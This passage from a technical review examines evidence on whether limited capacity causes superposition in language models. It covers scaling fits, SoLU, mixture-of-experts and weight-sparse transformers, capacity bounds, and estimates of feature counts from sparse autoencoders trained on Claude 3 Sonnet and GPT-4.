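The exponents that Liu and colleagues fit to language models describe the loss. To argue that the loss should follow the overlap, they assume that the final residual vector points exactly along the correct token's vector. Every other token then gets a score proportional to the cosine between its vector and the correct token's. When the cosines are small, the loss can be expanded in powers of them. The squared terms add up to a quantity that falls as 1/m. The expansion also contains the sum of the cosines themselves,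 which Liu and colleagues attribute to the language itself. For example, "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", which pulls their vectors together at any width.

They measured the loss of the four model families on four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀.

C and the exponent a were the same for all models, while L₀ had a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of family and collection. L₀ is the loss that would remain at infinite width, because some text is unpredictable. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width.

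The exponent for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, was derived from published results. The number of parameters grew as m to the power 2.52 ± 0.03, and the loss was inversely proportional to the number of parameters to the power 0.35 ± 0.02. Multiplying the two exponents gives 0.88 ± 0.06.

The Chinchilla calculation also shows how an exponent near 1 for width could arise without superposition. The measured exponent, 0.35, relates loss to the number of parameters, so the exponent for width depends on how developers combine width with depth. If the number of parameters grows as m³, the exponent for width is 1.05. If the developers had made the models wider without adding layers, the number of parameters would have grown roughly as m², and the same 0.35 would give 0.70.

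Liu and colleagues accept that the layers also contribute to the loss. They argue that developers balance width and depth nearly optimally, so both contributions should shrink at a similar rate. They didn't measure the contribution of depth, so we can't tell from the exponent how much of the improvement comes from reduced interference.

Counting tokens as features is a problem for this fit too, since the token vectors could be combinations of fewer properties. The output matrix is also the last step of the model, so its geometry doesn't directly show how many features the intermediate layers store or compute. Most of the evidence from probes and sparse autoencoders comes from those intermediate layers.

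nGPT, an architecture that keeps hidden states and the rows of weight matrices at length 1, reportedly trains faster and performs better than standard transformers. Liu and colleagues also compare this constraint with their reversed weight decay and suspect that it works by encouraging superposition. Testing this would require measuring how many features nGPT represents.

### Models with the same number of parameters

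Wider models normally have more parameters, and comparing models with equal parameter counts removes that difference. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024), a short theoretical note, starts from a 2020 finding by Jared Kaplan and co-workers that, at a fixed number of parameters, the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth can vary more than tenfold with very little effect on its performance. If interference between features were the main source of loss, a wider and shallower model should do noticeably better, unless having fewer layers hurts it about as much as the extra width helps.

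Katta compares model A with a model B that has twice the width and a quarter of the layers. Parameters grow roughly as the square of the width times the number of layers, so the two models have the same number. Katta counts one neuron per dimension in each layer, which gives B half as many neurons. If both models learned the same features, B would have to fit twice as many of them into each neuron. But the number of features that can share a neuron depends on how rarely the features are active, which is a property of the text and is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either equally good models learn different features, or superposition within a layer isn't a complete theory of how models represent features.

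The conclusion doesn't follow if model A has spare capacity, because B could then hold twice as many features per neuron without exceeding the limit. The argument also assumes that each feature belongs to one layer. A feature that stays in the residual stream throughout takes up room in every layer, and if all features did this, B would have half as many features per dimension as A. The note contains no experiments, but it identifies an unusually clean comparison, because pairs of models like A and B differ in width but not in size or performance.

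### Probing seven sizes of Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues examined how individual features change with model size. In the best layer of each of the seven Pythia models, they measured how probe performance varied with the number of neurons the probe used. The models were trained on the same text in the same order and range from 2,048 to 16,384 neurons per layer. If features shared neurons only for lack of room, probes should need fewer neurons per feature as the models grow.

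On average they did, but the features behaved very differently:

- **Features that gained a neuron.** Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons in larger models. Some of these features had a good single neuron only above a certain size.
- **Features that hardly changed.** Parts of speech and compound words needed about as many neurons in large models as in small ones.
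- **Features that became less sparse.** For some of the simplest properties of a token's spelling, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two mechanisms. First, models may learn features in order of how much they reduce the loss. Small models would then already have learned parts of speech, while only larger ones would learn rarer facts. Second, larger models may split broad features into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting online. A probe for capitals would then need several neurons in the larger model, although each would have a clearer meaning.

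Compound words are the clearest known case of features that share neurons, so the results for them matter most here. An eightfold increase in neurons per layer barely changed how many neurons the probes needed. Limited capacity could still be the cause of the sharing if larger models use their extra neurons to recognise more phrases. But without a count of the phrases each model recognises, the sweep can't support this explanation, because it would fit a rise, a fall or no change in the number of neurons needed.

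The average increase in sparsity is also hard to attribute to width. The best score is chosen from 32 layers in the largest model and only 6 in the smallest, so it can be higher in the largest model even if individual layers are no sparser. Two pairs of models could help separate the causes. Pythia 1B and 1.4B have the same width but 16 and 24 layers, and Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B both have 32 layers but widths of 2,560 and 4,096. Gurnee and colleagues present their results by model size and don't compare these pairs separately.

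### How more width can mean more superposition

A toy experiment shows that a wider network can have more features per dimension. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks to compress 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks represented only some of the features and shrank the vectors of the others almost to zero. Wider networks represented more features, and sufficiently wide ones represented all 10,000.

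Even the narrowest networks represented more features than they had dimensions. The number of features per dimension, and with it superposition, increased with width and peaked around the point where the network was wide enough to represent all the features.

Dropping a feature increases the loss by the same amount at any width, but representing it increases the loss less in a wider network, where there is less interference. Each increase in width therefore lets the network lower its loss by representing more features. Guo and colleagues estimate that a network starts to represent all the features at a width proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E the average number active. For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, the estimated width is about 265 times a constant of order one. The required width is larger if some features are more common than others.

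The loss also fell slowly with width before this transition, while the network was still adding features, and approximately as 1/m afterwards, once it represented them all. By this standard, the exponents near 1 that Liu and colleagues found would place language models beyond the transition, where more width reduces crowding among features. That holds only if the loss falls because interference decreases, and if the features are tokens or something equally easy to count. Language may contain a practically unlimited number of rarer features, in which case a larger model could always use its extra dimensions to represent more of them.

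### Softmax linear units

Making it costly for features to share neurons is a more direct intervention than changing the width. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at Anthropic shortly before their work on toy models. They replaced the usual nonlinearity in MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax turns a layer's weighted sums into positive shares that add up to 1, with by far the largest shares for the largest sums. Multiplying each sum by its share preserves a large activation on a single neuron and shrinks a pattern spread over many. The first two rows of the table apply this to a layer of eight neurons:

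| | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 4 on one neuron, 0 on the other seven | 2 on each of four neurons, 0 on the other four |
| After SoLU | 3.5 on one neuron | 0.44 on each of four neurons |
| Length of the vector after SoLU | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Length after an extra normalisation | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Both patterns start out as vectors of length 4, but the nonlinearity shrinks the spread-out one far more.

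Models that used SoLU without other changes performed only as well as standard models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added another normalisation step after the nonlinearity, and the loss disappeared. Across models of up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, a SoLU model with the extra step performed like a standard model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Training slowed by less than 1%.

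Three of the authors tested interpretability by looking at the text that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model, and called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the change raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers it raised the share only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance.

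The extra normalisation makes these numbers hard to interpret. It rescales every activation vector to about the same length, as the last row of the table shows. An annotator looking at activations before the normalisation can barely see a feature spread over four neurons, but later layers receive it at full strength. Elhage and colleagues give theoretical and experimental evidence that the architecture hides some features in this way. They also later lost confidence in the measure, because a neuron's strongest activations show only whether it has one meaning when it is strongly active. This is a serious weakness here because the architecture encourages large activations to be interpretable and may leave the rest of the superposition in the small ones.

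A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the standard nonlinearity scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models on interpretability. Part of SoLU's gain therefore came from the normalisation rather than from penalising shared neurons.

Elhage and colleagues call the results moderate evidence for superposition. Performance dropped before they added the normalisation, as one would expect if sharing neurons lets a model represent more features. But the new nonlinearity also changes the scale of the activations, which can make training harder, and they originally added the normalisation to fix this. If it worked for that reason, the drop is only weak evidence of superposition. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to check whether the small activations carry features that the model needs.

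### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models divide an MLP layer into several smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This adds neurons without activating more of them for each token. Features that rarely occur together could then be represented in different experts, which would reduce the need for features to share neurons.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) report that models became more monosemantic as the share of experts active at one time decreased. In earlier toy networks without experts, a feature could move abruptly into or out of superposition when its sparsity or importance changed. Chaudhari and colleagues found no such jumps in mixture-of-experts models. They think the share of active experts describes these models better than feature sparsity or importance does. Experts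 specialised in coherent combinations of features, but only with a suitable initialisation. On performance, Chaudhari and colleagues say only that such models may become more interpretable without getting worse.

Gemma 4 26B A4B, the mixture-of-experts model that did best in the search for neurons dedicated to two-word phrases, fits this pattern, but it also has far more neurons per layer than Gemma 3 4B. Comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a standard model that has the same number of neurons would show whether the division into experts matters.

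### Transformers with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI mainly restricted a model's connections rather than its activations. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a feature over many neurons or coordinates uses up scarce connections. They also limited activations mildly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

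To measure how tangled the models were, they wrote 20 simple tasks that require choosing between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping the loss on the task at a fixed low level, replacing the removed parts with their average activations. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections in the sparse model as in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

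The circuit for closing a string has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another activates positively on double quotes and negatively on single quotes. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the type of closing quote.

These two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections, so 32 of them serve other purposes or none. Gao and colleagues found that some units in their circuits responded to a single thing throughout the training text and others didn't, so sharing decreased but didn't disappear. They also chose the circuits they examined by hand for their apparent simplicity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) follows up by studying single weights. It reports that a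 substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

At a given total size, models with sparser weights had higher loss. Gao and colleagues call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think models trained this way are unlikely to ever match the most capable ones.

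Gao and colleagues' experiments on size come closest to testing capacity in a real language model. When they widened the network without adding nonzero weights, the loss fell and the circuits became smaller. If crowding forces features to share neurons, adding neurons should have these effects even without more nonzero weights. But the loss may also have fallen because a larger network has more places to put its nonzero weights, so it can express more functions with the same number of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this. They also didn't count features, so it is unclear how many features there were per dimension at any width.

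A higher loss under a constraint is also weak evidence about what the constraint removed, because almost any restriction on a network makes it predict worse. A better test would count the features lost under this constraint and under one that still lets features share neurons, such as shrinking the model. If the sparse models lost many more features than smaller dense models with the same loss, that would suggest that sharing neurons had allowed the unrestricted model to represent those features.

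The two interventions on real language models, softmax linear units and sparse weights, are still better evidence that limited capacity causes superposition than the comparisons between released models. In OPT, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, width grows with parameter count and usually depth, so the fitted exponents and probing results show only that representations change with size. Of the researchers covered here, only Liu and colleagues varied superposition while keeping width and data fixed, and more superposition lowered the loss in their toy networks. In a comparable experiment on language, researchers would train models of several widths but equal parameter counts on the same text, then count how many predefined features a single decoder can recover from each.

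## Estimating how many features a model represents

A count of a model's features would show directly whether they outnumber its dimensions, but published numbers usually count something else. Some are mathematical estimates of how many features could fit into a layer, which don't show whether the model represents that many. Others are the number of latents in a dictionary, which the researcher chooses. The number of features the model represents has to be inferred, and the assumptions behind the inference can change the answer by a factor of a thousand or more.

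### How many features could fit

The simplest estimate counts how many directions fit into the residual stream at nearly right angles to one another. Guha calls this number a model's representational capacity. No two directions may overlap by more than a tolerance, which Guha estimates from the token vectors. For random directions, the logarithm of the count grows roughly with the square of the tolerance, so if 1,000 directions fit at a tolerance of 0.05, about 1,000⁴, or a trillion, fit at 0.1. A modest error in the tolerance can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. Guha presents the result as an upper bound, and features have to share these directions with token vectors.

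Interference adds up over all the active features, so well-separated directions aren't enough for an accurate linear readout. For a model with F features, at most k of them active at once, Garg and colleagues showed that the width a linear readout needs grows almost as fast as k². A width of order k² log F is enough to keep every reading within a fixed error ε.

The construction writes each feature along a random direction and reads it along the same direction. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features with values of at most 1 can shift a reading by at most k × ε/k = ε. Random directions overlap this little once the width is of order log F divided by (ε/k)², so the required width grows as k².

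The lower limit on the layer's width is of order (k²/log k) log(F/k), even if the reading and writing directions differ. If the layer is too narrow, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. This creates so many interfering pairs that errors of the same sign from k features add up in at least one reading.

The number of features a layer can represent falls steeply as more of them are active at once. Under the k² log F rule, log F is proportional to 1/k² at a fixed width. If a layer is just wide enough for a million features at some value of k, doubling k reduces the number to the fourth root of a million, about 32. The layer could then represent more features if each had its own dimension.

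This guarantee covers the worst combination of active features, in which all the errors add up. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead considers any one combination chosen in advance and draws the directions at random. The errors then have mixed signs and mostly cancel. They grow with the square root of k, so the required width grows with k instead of k². Without noise, all readings are within ε of the true values with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

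m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2F/δ).

In simulations with 64 to 512 dimensions, a closely related estimate matched the observed failure rate well when failures were rare.

The table applies the formula to a layer with 4,096 dimensions, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%. An error below 0.5 is just small enough to tell a feature with the value 1 from an absent one. The middle column gives the same kind of estimate for the worst case.

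| Features active at once | Features guaranteed readable in every combination | Features readable in a given combination, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 890,000 | about 10⁵³ |
| 10 | no more than 4,096 | about 10²⁰ |
| 20 | no more than 4,096 | about 660 million |
| 30 | no more than 4,096 | about 130,000 |
| 40 | no more than 4,096 | no more than 4,096 |

These guarantees for random directions are conservative, so the true capacity is higher. As the number of active features rises from 20 to 40, the number in the last column falls from hundreds of millions to no more than the number of dimensions.

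Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real model. Sparse autoencoders don't give a reliable count, because their sparsity setting largely determines how many latents are active. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet described below, the average was under 300. If 300 features with random directions and values of 1 were active in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference would be about 0.27. About 3% of the absent features would then give readings above 0.5, which is about 32,000 false detections per token if the model has a million features. To avoid these errors, a model with that many active features would need weaker activations, better-arranged directions or a nonlinear way of reading them.

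A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation vector needs a width of only about C × k log(F/k), where F is the number of features, k is the number active at once, and C is a constant. Shi and colleagues note that this guarantee requires particular properties of the feature directions, which researchers would have to check in a trained network. The theorems also don't give C for such a network. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, C = 2 would allow about 78 billion features and C = 10 about 6,000. The constants in Garg and colleagues' bounds are unspecified too, so the bounds show how capacity changes with sparsity but can't be used to calculate it for a particular model.

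Numerical precision limits how many features any decoder can recover. If each of 4,096 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, an activation vector carries at most 32,768 bits. A feature present half the time needs one bit, so at most 32,768 independent features of this kind could be recovered exactly. The limit is higher for rarer features because they need fewer bits. It is about 2.9 million for features present once in 1,000 tokens, which need about 0.011 bits each, and about 1.5 billion for features present once in a million tokens.

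### Latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column gives the number of latents they found for San Francisco.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Latents for San Francisco |
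|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many live ones. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents. The test for dead latents can also misclassify rare latents as dead, because a latent that responds once in a billion tokens has only a 1% chance of being active in a sample of 10 million.

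The researchers then checked whether particular concepts had latents. They gave Claude a phrase naming the concept, took the five most active latents at the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The method could miss a latent that is less active than five others, so the true share may be higher.

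Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name occurred in text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is slightly less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. After the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

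This is one of the few regularities that connect dictionary size to something defined without the dictionary. However, it may describe the SAE more than the model. The team trained the SAEs on text very similar to Claude's training data, so they couldn't tell whether a latent was missing because the concept was rare in Claude's training data or because it was rare in the SAE's. For the boroughs, at least, Claude had the knowledge even where latents were missing.

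### Latents and error in GPT-4

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens. With a TopK SAE and two changes to the training, only 7% of the latents were dead by the same test, leaving about 15 million live. In experiments without these changes, up to 90% were dead. The number of live latents therefore depends heavily on the training method.

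They also measured how the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. For n latents, of which k are active, they fitted

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k),

where L is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activations. With their fitted values and k = 32, this becomes approximately

L = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20.

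The formula gives an error of 0.36 for 1 million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. Of that error, 0.20 remains however large the dictionary becomes. Halving the other 0.10 at 16 million latents would take about 70 times as many latents, or about 1.2 billion.

Estimating the number of features without latents from this curve is hard, because they may not cause all of the remaining error. Gao and colleagues suggest that the constant part may come from other kinds of structure in the activations or from unstructured noise. The error can therefore come from a mixture of rare features, badly reconstructed common ones and things that aren't features.

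They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error with k = 32, and that the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. One would expect this if larger models represent more features. But larger models may also have more features active at once, and 32 latents would then leave more of each activation vector unexplained even if the total number of features were the same. Raising k along with model size could help separate the two explanations.

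Low reconstruction error can't establish how many features a model represents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with a single active latent, by having a separate latent for every possible vector. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

### From a concept's frequency to a dictionary size

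The Anthropic team extrapolated from the relationship found in Claude 3 Sonnet to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a latent for it. That would take about 2.9 billion latents in total if 65% were dead, as in the largest Claude dictionary, or about 1.1 billion if 7% were dead, as OpenAI achieved. The concept would occur only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens used for GPT-4's dictionary, so the training text would probably have to grow too.

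Estimating the total number of features from one concept requires knowing how many concepts there are at each frequency. The Anthropic team speculates that their result may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. If the constant of proportionality is about 1, about N features occur at least once in N tokens.

Suppose a model trained on 10 trillion tokens learns every concept that occurs at least 1,000 times. The rarest of these occurs once in 10 billion tokens, so the model would have about 10 billion features. If it needed 100,000 occurrences to learn a concept, it would have 100 million, and if it needed only 100, it would have 100 billion. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

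- **The relationship continues.** The researchers observed it for up to 12 million live latents, and the calculation extends it nearly a thousandfold.
- **Names stand for features.** They tested single words with few other meanings and counted how often each word occurred. Features such as sarcasm or an error in code have no such word, and a latent can be active on text that never names its concept.
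- **Each concept has its own feature.** The researchers note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. Claude could represent many rare concepts in this way, without a separate feature for each.
- **The cutoff is known.** Nobody has measured how many times a model has to see a concept before it forms a feature for it.

The assumption that each concept has its own feature matters most when the estimate is used as evidence of superposition. A model that represents a billion concepts as combinations of 5,000 features may need no superposition, but the extrapolation would give the same estimate for it as for a model with a billion features.

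### What makes a count too high

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, as when a San Francisco latent split into eleven. If every live latent in Claude's smallest dictionary had split into eleven, there would be about 11 million, almost as many as in the largest dictionary, without any new subjects. The larger dictionaries did cover some new subjects, including a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest one. The researchers didn't measure how much of the growth came from splitting and how much from new subjects.

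Splitting a latent doesn't always inflate the feature count. Claude may have separate features for parts of San Francisco that the small dictionary had merged into one latent. Or it may have a single feature that the larger dictionary divides because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty. The finer latents would have sensible descriptions in both cases.

Curved features can produce a similar excess. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from Engels and co-workers that some concepts in language models occupy several dimensions instead of lying along one direction. A simple example is the circle of months that appeared in small word autoencoders, which could be called a single two-dimensional feature. But an SAE that may use only one latent at a time has to cover the circle with many directions. Latents spaced evenly around the circle leave an average of 18% of the variance unexplained if there are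 4 of them, 5% if there are 8 and 0.6% if there are 24, so adding latents keeps reducing the error.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studied how SAEs allocate latents to curved features, or manifolds. When the researchers trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. They then modeled SAE training as allocating latents among features. A feature that lies along one direction needs only one latent, so if all features were like this, the SAE would learn them in order of frequency and n latents would find n features. But when a very common feature is curved, another latent for it can lower the loss more than a first latent for a rare feature.

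In a simulation with one curved feature, which was also the most common, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents represented the curved feature. This happens when the error on the curved feature keeps falling as latents are added, but slowly enough that another latent always reduces the total error more there than it would on a rare feature.

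Their model also shows why the error curve for GPT-4 can't be turned into a feature count: two different cases would produce the same decline in error. An error that falls as n^(−0.163) could mean that every new latent captures a new feature and that the frequency of the i-th feature falls as 1/i^1.163. It could also mean that all features are curved and frequencies fall more steeply. If they fell as 1/i^1.5, a dictionary a hundred times larger would capture only about 35 times as many features.

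It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues varied the strength of the artificial features as well as their position on the curve, extra latents soon stopped helping the SAEs. They think this may be more realistic, in which case curved features would cause little trouble, but they leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of the curved ones. Latents spread over one curve should have near neighbours with cosine similarities close to 1, so researchers can look for the problem by checking a dictionary for such neighbours.

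Pairs of latents that point in opposite directions also inflate counts if both represent the same quantity. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, most latents active on more than 30% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B's dictionaries belong to such a pair. Such frequently active latents are a small part of a dictionary, so counting each pair once would barely change the total.

### What makes a count too low

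Absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a more general one on some inputs, can hide features that the model represents. In the earlier example, the latent for the word "short" also carried the direction for "starts with S", and the general latent stayed inactive on that word. Suppose 40% of the words beginning with S in a text are common words that each have a latent like this. The latent for "starts with S" is then active on at most 60% of the words it should detect. A researcher who requires a latent to find 80% of the cases would conclude that the dictionary has no latent for the feature, although the model represents it on all of these words.

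Some pairs of latents have no fixed meaning, so counting one concept per latent would miss most of what they can represent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes a pair in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to track two topics within a text, but the topics changed from text to text. In one text, one latent followed facts about casinos and the other a search for a buyer. In another, they followed healthcare and a press conference. The researchers pushed the model's activations along such pairs of directions, and a language model judged which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs they list, it found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

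An SAE's encoder may also be unable to read some features. Each latent applies one weighted sum and a threshold, which is close to the linear readout in Garg and colleagues' theorem. Vompa points out that a transformer can in principle decode in several steps, correcting its first estimate in later ones. A model that does this could store features more densely than a standard SAE can read them. Whether trained language models do so is unknown.

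The unexplained error may also contain features that the dictionaries missed. The Claude dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on the usual measure, which compares the loss with that of a model whose residual stream is set to zero. The missing part of the activations has a large effect on GPT-4's predictions, but the size of that effect doesn't show how many features are missing. A few badly reconstructed common features could raise the loss as much as millions of absent rare ones.

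### Whether any published total deserves trust

None of these studies provides a trustworthy total. The 12 million for Claude 3 Sonnet and the 15 million for GPT-4 are counts of live latents, and both would change with a different dictionary size or training method. The Anthropic team writes that it has no estimate of the number of features, suspects its dictionaries are short by orders of magnitude, and isn't sure that counting all the features is the right way to think about the problem. It also expects that finding every feature with current methods would take far more computing power than training Claude did.

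Superposition requires only that the total exceed the number of dimensions. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's width, but even if it were 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, 12 million latents would be about 730 times that. Dividing by 11 for splitting and by 2 for opposite pairs would still leave more than 500,000 latents, about 33 per dimension. But the latents could represent combinations of simpler features, since 3,500 features of one kind and 3,500 of another can form more than 12 million pairs.

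Because the Anthropic team listed its concepts in advance, their number does not depend on the dictionary size a researcher chooses. The team listed between 400 and 800 concepts across the four categories, fewer than the 2,304 dimensions of a small model such as Gemma 2 2B.
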